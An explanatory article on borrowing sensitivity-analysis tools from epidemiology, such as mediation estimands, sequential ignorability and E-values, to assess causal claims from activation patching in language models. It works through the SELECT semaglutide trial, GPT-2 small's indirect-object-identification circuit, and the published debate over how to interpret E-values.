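# Sensitivity Analysis Tools from Epidemiology and Their Use for Interpretability Claims

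## What a mediation claim says, and how patching tests it

Sensitivity analysis calculates how a conclusion changes as the analyst relaxes an assumption behind it by stated amounts. Epidemiologists use it because they often cannot run the experiment they want. A study that links a diet to heart disease has to assume that no unmeasured confounder (an unrecorded variable that affects both the diet and the disease) produces the link, and the study's own data usually cannot test that. So epidemiologists report how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. An E-value is a single number for how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away the association. In mediation analysis, the study of how a cause produces its effect, analysts can increase sensitivity parameters until the finding disappears. Analysts can also drop the assumption altogether and compute bounds,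 which give the range of answers that the data still permit.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Its researchers also make causal claims, such as that one component of a language model mediates a behaviour. Their usual evidence is activation patching, which means running the network on one input while replacing a component's activation with its value from another run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state such claims in the language of causal inference, beginning with the estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to measure. Epidemiologists developed that language by studying patients, and an example about a patient is easier to start with.

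### A drug, a waistline and a heart attack

Semaglutide is a diabetes and weight-loss drug. The SELECT trial randomly assigned 17,604 people with cardiovascular disease and overweight or obesity, but without diabetes, to weekly injections of semaglutide or placebo. The drug cut major cardiovascular events (cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal stroke) by 20%, a hazard ratio of 0.80. In *Semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes by baseline and changes in adiposity measurements*, Deanfield, Lincoff and colleagues (2025) examined whether the drug works by making people thinner. When they added each patient's changing waist circumference to the regression, the hazard ratio moved from 0.80 to 0.86, and they concluded that waist reduction "mediated or marked" 33% of the benefit. Adding body weight instead only changed the hazard ratio to 0.81.

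Here the drug is the treatment, waist circumference is the mediator (a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect) and the cardiovascular event is the outcome. But comparing two regressions does not define the quantity that the 33% is a share of. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* attributes most of the confusion in mediation analysis to people fitting models before they have defined the causal quantity they want.

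The definition uses potential outcomes. Write a for the drug and a′ for placebo. M(a) is the waist a given person would have on the drug, and M(a′) the waist the same person would have on placebo. Y(a, m) is the outcome that person would have on the drug with a waist of m. The total effect is what the trial measured:

TE = E[Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))]

where E is the average over the population. The natural indirect effect (NIE) changes only the mediator:

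NIE = E[Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))]

Suppose everyone takes the drug, and each person's waist is then set back to what it would have been on placebo, while the drug's other effects stay in place. The NIE is the difference this makes to the average outcome. The rest of the total effect, E[Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a′))], is the natural direct effect.

The term Y(a, M(a′)) can't be observed for anyone in any trial, because that person would have to be on the drug while having the waist size they would have had off it.

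### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that the average can still be computed from ordinary trial data under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. It is an identifying assumption, one that lets an analyst calculate a causal quantity from the available data and that those data usually cannot test. It has a treatment part and a mediator part. With A for the treatment a person actually got, X for covariates recorded before treatment, and s and t each standing for either drug or placebo:

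Treatment part: {Y(s, m), M(t)} ⊥ A | X = x

Mediator part: Y(s, m) ⊥ M(t) | A = t, X = x

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with". The treatment part means that, among people with the same covariates, who got the drug is unrelated to how their waists and hearts would respond. The mediator part means that, among people with the same covariates and in the same arm of the trial, waist size is as good as randomly assigned. Every treatment and every mediator value must also have some chance of occurring at each level of X. The mediator part is stricter than it looks, because X may contain only variables from before treatment. Diet during the trial could violate it, since semaglutide suppresses appetite and what people eat can affect both their waists and their arteries. Recording diet during the trial and adjusting for it would not fix the problem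 without a further assumption.

If both parts hold and the mediator has two levels, the NIE is the treatment's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome among the treated. SELECT's published counts are enough for a rough calculation by hand, with the event rate as the outcome and no covariates. The mediator here is whether a person's waist shrank by at least 4 cm in 20 weeks, which happened to 57% of people on semaglutide and 21% on placebo. After week 20, people on semaglutide had 1.86 events per 100 person-years if their waist had shrunk that much and 2.27 if it had not. The product is 0.35 × (−0.41), or about −0.14 events per 100 person-years. The total effect after week 20 was −0.41 (2.04 on semaglutide against 2.45 on placebo), so the mediated share is about 35%, close to the published 33%.

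Both figures depend on the mediator part holding. Randomisation takes care of the treatment part, since a computer assigned the injections and nothing about the patients can explain who got which. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that a person's level on the mediator is itself a response to the treatment, and that researchers usually cannot randomise people to it. Nobody assigned the changes in waist size here, so whatever else makes some waists shrink more than others stays in the comparison.

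The placebo group in SELECT provides an example of this. People there who lost at least 5% of their weight in the first 20 weeks went on to have 3.1 events per 100 person-years, against 2.3 for those who lost less and 2.5 for those who gained. The weight loss presumably didn't harm them. Deanfield and colleagues suspect that some were losing weight because they were ill, and that the illness also raised their cardiovascular risk. Illness would then be an unmeasured confounder of mediator and outcome. Randomisation spreads such people evenly over the two arms, but it does not separate illness from weight loss within an arm.

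Illness of this kind would hide some of the benefit of a smaller waist and so push the mediated share down. Other confounders would push it up. For example, patients who inject faithfully may lose more fat and also take their other heart medicines. The trial paper's claim that waist reduction accounted for "no more than 33%" of the benefit therefore calls for caution. *GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control*, a review, lists unmeasured confounding and measurement error as limits of the analysis and then calls the unexplained 67% a lower bound on other mechanisms. Neither limit supports that, because random error in measuring waists would typically make the mediated share too small and the unexplained share too large, and confounding can bias the shares in either direction. Enrolling more patients would not settle the question of confounding, since Imai and colleagues show that the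 data contain no information on whether the mediator part of the assumption holds.

### The same question inside GPT-2 small

The network example is a grammar task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model has to detect that one name occurs twice and produce the other, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. The model has 144 attention heads, units that move information from one position in the text to another, and the explanation involves 26 of them in 7 classes. This explanation remains the standard test case, partly because Wang and colleagues worked out so much of it by hand.

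A claim such as "this head mediates IOI" has the same structure as the claim about waists. The treatment is the prompt, the mediator is the head's output, and the outcome is how far the model scores the right name above the wrong one. The population is a distribution of prompts.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt that elicits the behaviour, here the sentence above, and the experimenter stores the activations. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt that does not elicit it. Zhang and Nanda change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a book to" and the right answer becomes "John". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the chosen head's output with the one stored from the clean run. The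 rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

To score the runs, researchers mostly use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next word before it turns scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", in all three runs. Something that raises both names equally cancels out. The normalised recovery then puts the patched run on a scale between the other two:

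recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

For example, if the clean run scores +3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run −1.5, the recovery is 1.5/6, or 0.25. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch that merely damages the model also moves the logit difference, because a damaged model no longer gives the wrong name a higher logit. With the numbers above, a patch that made the logits of "Mary" and "John" equal would score 0.5 on this scale even if it carried no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the two names separately.

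With that caveat, patching lets anyone run the model to observe the outcome under one treatment with the mediator at its value under the other. A trial of semaglutide can't observe this outcome, so epidemiologists have to infer it by assuming sequential ignorability. Because the experimenter sets the mediator directly, for a given pair of prompts no unmeasured factor can confound the mediator's effect on the outcome, as illness could confound the effect of waist size in the trial.

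### Noising, denoising, and which of them is the NIE

Patching a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt, as above, is called denoising. Noising is the reverse, patching the head's output from the corrupted run into a run on the clean prompt. In the notation used for patients, a is now the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted one, and Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)).

| | Noising | Denoising |
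|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the patched run | clean | corrupted |
| Activation written in | from the corrupted run | from the clean run |
| Quantity | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) |
| What the experimenter looks for | does the behaviour break? | does the behaviour return? |
| Name in Vaidvanathan and colleagues | NIE | pure indirect effect |
| Other names | total indirect effect (Robins) | natural indirect effect (Pearl) |

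Papers define the names in the last two rows differently. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, hold the clean prompt fixed, so their NIE is what noising measures. Pearl's 2001 definition holds the baseline treatment fixed, so his NIE is what denoising measures. Medical statisticians also vary in their usage, although *Methods of analysis for survival outcomes with time-updated mediators* defines the NIE with the treated condition fixed, as the formula for semaglutide did. From here on, NIE means the noising quantity. Comparing numbers across papers requires knowing which prompt each patched run used.

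The choice between noising and denoising can decide the result. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which a component C responds only if A and B are both intact. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A restores the behaviour, and noising A has no visible effect because B is still intact. So when a clean-into-corrupted patch leaves the output unchanged, the patched component may still carry the relevant information but have no effect until another component is also restored. *PatchLens* (2026), in its introduction to the method, is too quick to conclude from such a result that the information was elsewhere.

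Real heads behave like this. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), which copies the right name to the output, over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of all 144 heads. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth largest. The gap between these two effects is the interaction term, the part of a component's patching effect that depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

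Semaglutide appears to show the same thing. Repeating the hand calculation with placebo as the fixed treatment lowers the mediated share from 35% to roughly zero, because people on placebo had about 2.4 to 2.5 events per 100 person-years whether or not their waists shrank by 4 cm. A smaller waist may help only alongside the drug, or illness may mask its benefit in the placebo group. Chance could also produce a gap this large, and Deanfield and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms in how waist change related to later events.

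### Three questions inside the word "robust"

Someone who asks whether a mediation result is robust may be asking about sampling error, a failed identifying assumption, or a change of estimand. These questions require different tools, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Sampling error is the scatter that comes from studying these patients or prompts and not others from the same population. It is large in the hand calculation on waists, where the 35% has a 95% interval from about 4% to about 67%, even treating the total effect and the shift in waists as known exactly. Patching has sampling error too, because the claim is normally about a behaviour across many prompts, even though the same model on the same pair of prompts gives the same number every time. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the score is then an estimate with a variance,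 which researchers seldom report. Confidence intervals, bootstraps (recomputing the result on random resamples of the data) and more prompts address only sampling error.

A failed identifying assumption produces an error that does not shrink with more data. Ten SELECT trials would give a very precise estimate of the mediated share, but hidden illness would still bias it. E-values, sensitivity parameters and bounds are tools for assessing this kind of error. In patching, the experimenter controls the mediator, which removes the ordinary confounder for a given pair of prompts, so the main concern is other assumptions. Imai and colleagues' framework, for example, assumes that the outcome depends only on the mediator's value, not on how the mediator got that value. A researcher who overwrites an activation makes the same assumption.

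Two analyses can give different answers and both be correct if their estimands differ. Deanfield and colleagues, for example, estimated the effect through two different mediators, and found that waist accounted for a third of the benefit and weight for almost none. The estimand can also change when the mediator stays the same, as it did for the IOI heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted their prompts by using names that never repeat, L5H5, a head that helps detect the repeated name, had the second-largest NIE in the model. When they swapped the names instead, so that a name still repeated, L5H5 fell out of the top 26. Removing the repetition tests which heads respond to it, while swapping the names tests which heads track who is repeated. Confidence intervals and E-values can't determine which of these is the right estimand. It helps to state the estimand, rerun the analysis under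 other reasonable choices, and report the tipping point, the smallest departure from the original analysis at which the conclusion no longer holds.

Whether a change in wording counts as sampling variation or as a change of estimand depends on the claim. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates resampling variance, which comes from drawing fresh prompts from one distribution, from rephrasing variance, which comes from wording the same content differently, and finds that rewording often changes which components the method selects. If the claim is about one sentence template, a new template is a new estimand. But templates are part of the population when the claim covers IOI in any phrasing, so a study that uses a single template has a sample size of one, even if the researcher varies the names in it.

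## Calculating an E-value and judging what it shows

In the 1950s, statisticians knew that smokers died of lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. He had data linking smoking preference to whether twins were identical or fraternal, which made such a gene possible. Schield (2025) recounts in *Does Tylenol Cause Autism?* that Jerome Cornfield agreed no statistical test could detect confounding, but pointed out that a confounder can explain away an association only if it is strong enough. Cornfield and colleagues published this argument in 1959.

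The algebra is short. Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Smokers will then appear to be at higher risk by the ratio

RR = (1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

This ratio can't exceed k or p₁/p₀. It reaches k only if every smoker carries the gene and no non-smoker does. So a gene that explained a tenfold risk would have to multiply the risk by at least ten and also be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. This requirement, called Cornfield's condition, rules out any gene that more than 10% of non-smokers carry, because more than 100% of smokers would then have to carry it.

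### The bias factor

A confounder can meet both thresholds and still not explain the whole association. A gene that raised the risk exactly tenfold and was exactly ten times as common among smokers could produce a risk ratio of at most 5.3, leaving about half of the tenfold ratio unexplained. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) uses a formula that combines the two associations. In its subscripts, E is the exposure (called the treatment so far), D is the outcome and U is the unmeasured confounder.

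RR_UD is the largest risk ratio for the outcome between any two categories of the confounder, within either exposure group. RR_EU measures how unevenly the confounder falls across the groups. For each category of U, divide its share among the exposed by its share among the unexposed, and take the largest result. If 40% of mothers who don't breastfeed smoke, against 20% of mothers who do, RR_EU is 2. Both ratios refer to what is left after adjustment for the measured covariates. The bias factor is then

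B = RR_UD × RR_EU / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

and a confounder of this strength can have inflated the observed risk ratio by a factor of B at most. The true ratio is therefore at least RR/B. For a protective association, with a ratio below 1, the analyst multiplies by B instead.

B can be derived from the expression for the gene. If p₁/p₀ stays fixed, the apparent risk ratio grows as the gene becomes more common, and it peaks when every smoker carries it. Setting p₁ = 1, p₀ = 1/RR_EU and k = RR_UD turns the expression into B. The general result also holds for confounders with many categories, for several confounders at once, and for confounders whose effect differs between the exposure groups. Older techniques often had to assume that these cases did not occur.

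VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a Brazilian case-control study of infant feeding. Infants who got only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants who got only breast milk, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The investigators had adjusted for age, birth weight, social status, the mother's education and family income, but not for smoking. Suppose smoking multiplied the risk of respiratory death by up to 4 and was twice as common among the formula-feeding mothers. Then

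B = (4 × 2) / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6

Dividing the estimate and its interval by 1.6 gives a risk ratio of about 2.4 (1.1 to 5.4). Confounding by smoking of that strength could explain much of the association, but not all.

### Solving for the E-value

The 4 and the 2 are guesses, and an investigator who wants a result to look robust can guess low. VanderWeele and Ding's remedy was to solve for the strength that would be just enough. Set both ratios to the same value E, and set B equal to the observed risk ratio:

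RR = E² / (2E − 1)

E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

The solution E is the E-value, which is unrelated to the "e-values" of sequential testing. The quadratic's other root is ruled out because it is below 1, and neither ratio can be less than 1. For the infant-feeding study, the E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or about 7.26. If a risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value.

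VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, the value that means no association. Here that end is 1.8, so the E-value is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3.0. If the interval includes 1, this E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed for the interval to reach 1. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) explain in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* that in at least 95% of repeated samples, if both of the confounder's true ratios are smaller than the E-value for the limit, adjusting for the confounder would not reverse the direction of the association.

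A confounder with one ratio below 7.26 could still explain away the infant-feeding result if the other ratio were high enough. If it multiplied the risk of death by 5, it would have to be 14 times as common among the formula-fed, and if it multiplied the risk by 4, 117 times as common. A confounder that multiplied the risk by less than 3.9 could not explain the result however unevenly it was distributed, which is Cornfield's condition again. The E-value therefore rules out only confounders with both ratios below 7.26.

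VanderWeele and Ding worked through two more studies of breastfeeding. The ratio for ovarian cancer is an odds ratio, which is close to a risk ratio when the outcome is rare.

| Association | Ratio (95% interval) | E-value, estimate | E-value, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula feeding and respiratory death | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
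| Breastfeeding and the mother's ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The leukaemia result has a p-value below 0.001 and the ovarian cancer result has one of 0.006, so the evidence that an association exists is stronger for leukaemia. But a confounder with ratios of only 1.8 could explain away the leukaemia association, and one with ratios of 1.4 could shift its confidence interval to include 1. VanderWeele and Ding think a confounder of that size is quite plausible. A larger study could make the p-value arbitrarily small, but the strength of the association limits how high the E-value for the confidence limit can go. The ovarian cancer result has higher E-values, but that study had not adjusted for socioeconomic status, which leaves more confounding to account for.

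The E-values are much larger for Fisher's problem. VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 20.9 for the association between regular smoking and death from lung cancer in a cohort of 187,783 men, and 15.9 for the confidence limit.

The formula takes a risk ratio, but studies often report something else. Odds ratios and hazard ratios can be used directly when fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio is a workable substitute. For a difference in means, VanderWeele and Ding divide the difference by the outcome's standard deviation to get d, then use exp(0.91 × d) as an approximate risk ratio. A study of men exposed to phenobarbital in the womb found intelligence scores 4.77 points lower, on a test with a standard deviation of 11.38. That converts to a risk ratio of about 1.46 and an E-value of 2.28. The second decimal place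 means little because the conversion combines two approximations.

The semaglutide trial needs no E-value for its randomised comparison of drug and placebo, but it does need one for the link between waist size and later events. Among people on the drug, the event rate was 1.22 times as high in those whose waists had not shrunk by 4 cm as in those whose waists had. The E-value is about 1.7 for this estimate and roughly 1.2 for the confidence limit closer to 1. Illness or regular use of the injections could easily be that strongly associated with both waist change and events. This E-value covers only the second half of the path, from waist size to events. The indirect effect as a whole needs a further argument, which comes with the bounds.

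The target does not have to be a risk ratio of 1. The E-value for any other target comes from dividing the observed ratio by that target and applying the same formula. One study of antidepressants in pregnancy found a ratio of 1.06 for heart defects in the infant (0.93 to 1.22), which is close to 1, but a confounder with both ratios equal to 1.5 could have reduced a true ratio of 1.20 to that estimate. An E-value is thus the tipping point at which a confounder whose two ratios are equal becomes strong enough to account for the difference between the estimate and the target.

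### How researchers have used it

E-values became popular quickly, perhaps because they take a minute to calculate. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, searched for every paper up to the end of 2018 that cited either of the two founding papers and gave E-values for its own data. They found 87 papers with 516 E-values. For comparison, they looked for papers without E-values in the same issues of the same journals, and obtained 69 matched pairs with effects of similar size.

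In only 14 of the 87 papers, the authors judged that leftover confounding probably threatened any main conclusion. These judgments seem to have had little relation to the size of the E-value. The median was 1.88 where authors thought confounding likely to affect the result and 1.82 where they thought it unlikely. An E-value of 1.82 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.25. Only 19 of the papers compared their E-values with the typical strength of confounders in the field, and without that comparison it is hard to see what grounds the authors had for being reassured.

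VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that the review documents misuse, but find the E-values for confidence limits somewhat reassuring. The median was 1.49 in studies whose authors thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.28 in the others, although nobody tested the difference formally. More seriously, they note that at least a quarter of the studies in the first group had an E-value of 1 for the limit, meaning that the confidence interval included no association even before accounting for confounding. Of the 87 papers, 33 gave an E-value only for the estimate.

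In 52 of the 69 matched papers, however, the authors did not mention unmeasured confounding. Kaufman (2020), in *Cynical epidemiology*, notes that specific confounders came up in 26 of the E-value papers and in 16 of their matches. So authors who calculated E-values wrote more about confounding than those who didn't, though in 44 of the 69 E-value papers they raised it to conclude that it was unlikely to matter. Blum and colleagues worry that easy automation makes poor handling of confounding worse. Their data can't settle that, because nobody knows what the same authors would have written without the E-value, and researchers with robust results may be more inclined to calculate one.

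Poole (2020), in *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*, found that none of the 87 papers contained any sensitivity analysis of uncontrolled confounding other than the E-value. The E-value's inventors had meant it as a minimum. According to Kaufman, more than half of the papers did contain a sensitivity analysis of some other kind, so their authors had heard of the idea.

Selective reporting probably also makes published results look more robust to confounding than they are. Ludovic Trinquart, Sandro Galea and colleagues calculated E-values across whole fields of epidemiology, whether or not the original investigators had done so, and their results suggested that confounding could explain most of the associations in those fields. VanderWeele and Mathur observe that the E-values for confidence limits in the 2018 sample look somewhat larger than these field-wide values, as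 one would expect if researchers report E-values when they help their case. *TWO AUTHORS REPLY* (Trinquart and Galea, 2019) defends the field-wide calculations against a critic.

Later papers interpret the same E-value differently. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* reports an E-value of 1.16 for the limit of one association, with stomach-acid drugs, and lists it among results that support the robustness of the findings. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, on the class of drugs that includes semaglutide, reports the same value and describes the robustness as only modest. The second reading is right, and arguably generous, because an E-value of 1.16 for a limit means that the confidence interval ends only about 0.02 from 1.

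### Does the number add anything?

Critics of the E-value agree that it is only a transformation of the risk ratio. Anyone with the estimate and its confidence interval can calculate it, and it contains no information about which confounders exist or how common they are. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, think this makes it misleading.

VanderWeele and colleagues concede the mathematical point but defend the E-value's scale. Most people can't tell from a confidence limit of 1.12 that its E-value is nearly 1.5, so they can't see how much confounding it would survive. They compare two imaginary studies with the same estimate of 1.18, one with an interval from 1.04 to 1.33 and the other from 1.12 to 1.24. Readers would probably treat the two as similar evidence, yet the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders with ratios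 of 1.24 for both exposure and outcome are much more common. This is a fair defence of the E-value as a unit conversion, but in making it they also concede that whether 1.49 is a lot has to be judged on other grounds.

### A worst case for prevalence

*The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, by MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), points out an assumption behind a method that its inventors present as assumption-free. The bias factor describes the extreme case in which every exposed person has the confounder, as the substitution p₁ = 1 showed.

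The assumption makes a large difference. A two-category confounder with both ratios at 7.26, the E-value for infant feeding, would reduce the risk ratio of 3.9 to 1 if all the formula-fed infants had it. If half of them had it, the ratio would fall to about 1.35, and if only 2% had it, to about 3.5.

VanderWeele and Ding said in 2017 that a rare confounder would bias an estimate less, and they counted not having to specify a prevalence as a strength of the E-value. VanderWeele and colleagues later said that when the confounder is known to be rare, the E-value is extremely conservative and perhaps best avoided. A worst case is about all anyone can calculate for a confounder nobody has thought of. But anyone can look up how many mothers smoke, so a worst-case calculation for maternal smoking leaves out available information. For that reason, MacLehose and colleagues call E-values for known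 but unmeasured confounders irresponsible.

A related technical objection does not affect the E-value itself. VanderWeele and Ding had described their bounds as sharp, meaning that the true risk ratio could be as low as RR/B. Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, showed that this sometimes fails when the exposure and the outcome are both common. Suppose 90% of people are exposed, and the risk is 99% among them and 90% among the rest, a ratio of 1.1. If everyone were exposed, the overall risk would be at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, from the people already exposed. If nobody were exposed, the risk would be at most 0.99, because the tenth who are already unexposed have a risk of 90%. The true ratio is therefore at least 0.9, whatever the confounding. With both confounder ratios at 10, RR/B is 0.21, which is lower than the true ratio could be.

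But Sjölander also proved that the bound is always sharp where it equals 1, which is the point that defines the E-value. A confounder with both ratios at the E-value could therefore always, in principle, remove the whole association. Peña (2022), in *Simple yet sharp sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, offers different bounds that are sharp throughout, can be tighter, and use one fewer parameter.

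### Many confounders at once

The dispute matters most when several confounders are unmeasured, because RR_UD and RR_EU then describe all of them together. John Ioannidis and colleagues objected that dozens of weak confounders could together have ratios well above an E-value that seems reassuring. Greenland made the opposite objection, that adjusting for strong covariates such as age and sex already removes much of the bias that unmeasured factors could cause, so a low E-value makes a study look worse than it is. Poole doubts that unsuspected confounders have often turned out to explain associations people took seriously.

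Sjölander and Greenland tested both worries on real records. They followed 288,253 Swedish cancer patients for psychiatric diagnoses for up to five years. Of these patients, 22% had used non-aspirin anti-inflammatory painkillers in the year before their cancer diagnosis. Sjölander and Greenland treated the fourteen recorded confounders as the complete list, and so took the risk ratio adjusted for all of them, 1.15, as the true one. Then they left some of the confounders out of the adjustment. Because the data still included the omitted confounders, they could calculate RR_UD and RR_EU directly, which nobody can do in an ordinary study.

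With no adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24 and its E-value 1.79, close to the published medians. The hidden confounders' actual ratios were 9.93 for the exposure and 261 for the outcome. With those values, the formula gives a useless lower bound of 0.13 for the true risk ratio, even though the real bias was only 7%. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced the bias to under 1% but raised the lower bound only to 0.70. The bound did not pass 1 until the model included eleven of the fourteen confounders.

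The ratios are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of fourteen variables, which hardly any patients have. Both objections were right about this dataset. An analyst reassured by 1.79 would have underestimated how strong the confounders were, and one who knew their strength would have greatly overestimated the bias they caused. The seven per cent figure makes that bias look somewhat smaller than it was, because the confounders produced more than a third of the apparent excess risk (the part of the ratio above 1). Sjölander and Greenland allow that other datasets may have more confounding, but extreme combinations will be rare wherever there are many variables.

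VanderWeele and colleagues had offered two replies to the problem in 2019. One was that if unmeasured confounders could plausibly raise the risk fivefold after adjustment, perhaps the researcher should find better data instead. The Swedish simulation is strong evidence against this advice, because ratios far above 5 occurred with a small bias.

The other reply is to consider a coarser version of the confounder. A researcher rarely needs to remove all the bias, and adjusting for a confounder grouped into a few categories usually removes nearly all of it. VanderWeele and colleagues constructed a confounder with no upper limit, for which RR_EU is infinite and RR_UD is 55.6. Adjusting for it in five categories gets within 1% of the right answer, and the grouped version has ratios of only 2.17 and 1.55. Sjölander and Greenland accept the argument but doubt that anyone can use it, since it requires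 guessing the strength of an imaginary grouping of variables that nobody measured. Their doubt seems right for a confounder that combines many genes and habits, but for a single variable such as income, a researcher can picture and look up how the top fifth of people compares with the bottom fifth.

By this stage the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. VanderWeele and Mathur write that the E-value helps most when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when the analyst has adjusted for every known confounder and worries about an unknown one. Sjölander and Greenland agree in principle but say such studies are uncommon. When there is one known unmeasured confounder, they would use the E-value to screen whether it is worth a proper analysis. The two sides still disagree about how common these studies are, which a formula can't settle.

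### One bias, and no pass mark

The E-value covers only confounding. Participant selection, measurement error, missing data and reporting only favorable results can each produce an association without any confounder. VanderWeele and Ding noted this limitation in the original paper. Bounds that combine several biases now exist, but Sjölander and Greenland suspect that each added bias worsens the problem of extreme worst cases.

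They also refused to set a threshold, because they thought the 0.05 cut-off for p-values had already done enough harm. Two papers on cannabis and cancer, *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis, cannabidiol* and *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver of Increasing Testicular Cancer Rates*, nonetheless give 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal relationship. Both also wrongly expand "E-value" as "expected value". An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.04, so almost any association that a large study can detect would meet that threshold.

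No single E-value threshold could work across subjects, because confounders differ in strength from one outcome to another. VanderWeele and colleagues use suicide and death from any cause as an example. Several known risk factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or ten, but few factors raise overall mortality that much, so an E-value of 2 is stronger evidence in a study of mortality. The variables that investigators have adjusted for matter as much. An E-value of 2.5 after adjustment for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth is stronger evidence than one of 2.5 after adjustment for a college degree alone, because an unmeasured confounder in the better-adjusted study would have to act through a route that none of the five variables captures.

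The E-value also depends on which exposure levels are compared. If each extra unit of an exposure multiplies the risk by 1.1, the E-value is 1.43 for a one-unit difference and 2.60 for a five-unit difference, with the same data and model. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that this makes sense, since groups further apart in exposure are also likely to differ more on the confounder. That is true, but it means the larger E-value doesn't show that the finding is more robust, because it applies to a different estimand.

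### Reading an E-value

It helps to look first at the E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1, and then at which exposure levels the investigators compared and what they adjusted for. If a paper gives only the E-value for the estimate, the one for the limit takes one line to calculate, and it is simply 1 when the interval includes 1.

The next step is to name a confounder and look for evidence of how strong it is. VanderWeele and Mathur ask authors to do this themselves, using earlier studies that measured the missing variable. The ratio for the exposure, RR_EU, is easy to get backwards because it compares how common the confounder is among exposed and unexposed people, whereas published studies often report how much the confounder changes the chance of being exposed. Odds ratios also need converting to risk ratios, since they can be far larger when the variable is common.

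When both ratios are available, calculating B is better than comparing each ratio with the E-value. A confounder with ratios of 10 and 4 has one ratio above the infant-feeding E-value of 7.26, but its B is 3.1, too small to explain a risk ratio of 3.9. If the confounder's prevalence in each group is also known, the formula for Fisher's gene gives a better estimate of the bias. Suppose 40% of formula-feeding mothers and 20% of breastfeeding mothers smoked, and smoking multiplied the infant's risk by 4. The bias would be 2.2/1.6, or about 1.4, instead of the worst-case B of 1.6, and the corrected risk ratio would be about 2.8 (1.3 to 6.3).

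When nobody can name a confounder, the E-value can be judged against the measured covariates. This practice is called calibration, and it is also used for the sensitivity parameters in mediation analysis. GRADE, a working group that sets standards for rating medical evidence, has proposed comparing the E-value of a meta-analysis with a measured "reference confounder", and *How to report E-values for meta-analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2022) recommends improvements to the proposal. If a study omits several important confounders, even a large E-value should not reassure readers, and the study needs an analysis that specifies how common those confounders are and how they overlap.

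A small E-value means that the evidence for an effect is weak, but it isn't evidence against the effect. Sjölander reanalysed the 65- to 69-year-olds in the smoking cohort and found that 12.4% of the men who had smoked died within 44 months, compared with 9.8% of those who had never smoked. The risk ratio is 1.28 and the E-value is about 1.9, in the range where authors in the 2018 sample disagreed about whether to worry. Other evidence was needed to show that smoking does kill people.

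## Relaxing sequential ignorability with a sensitivity parameter

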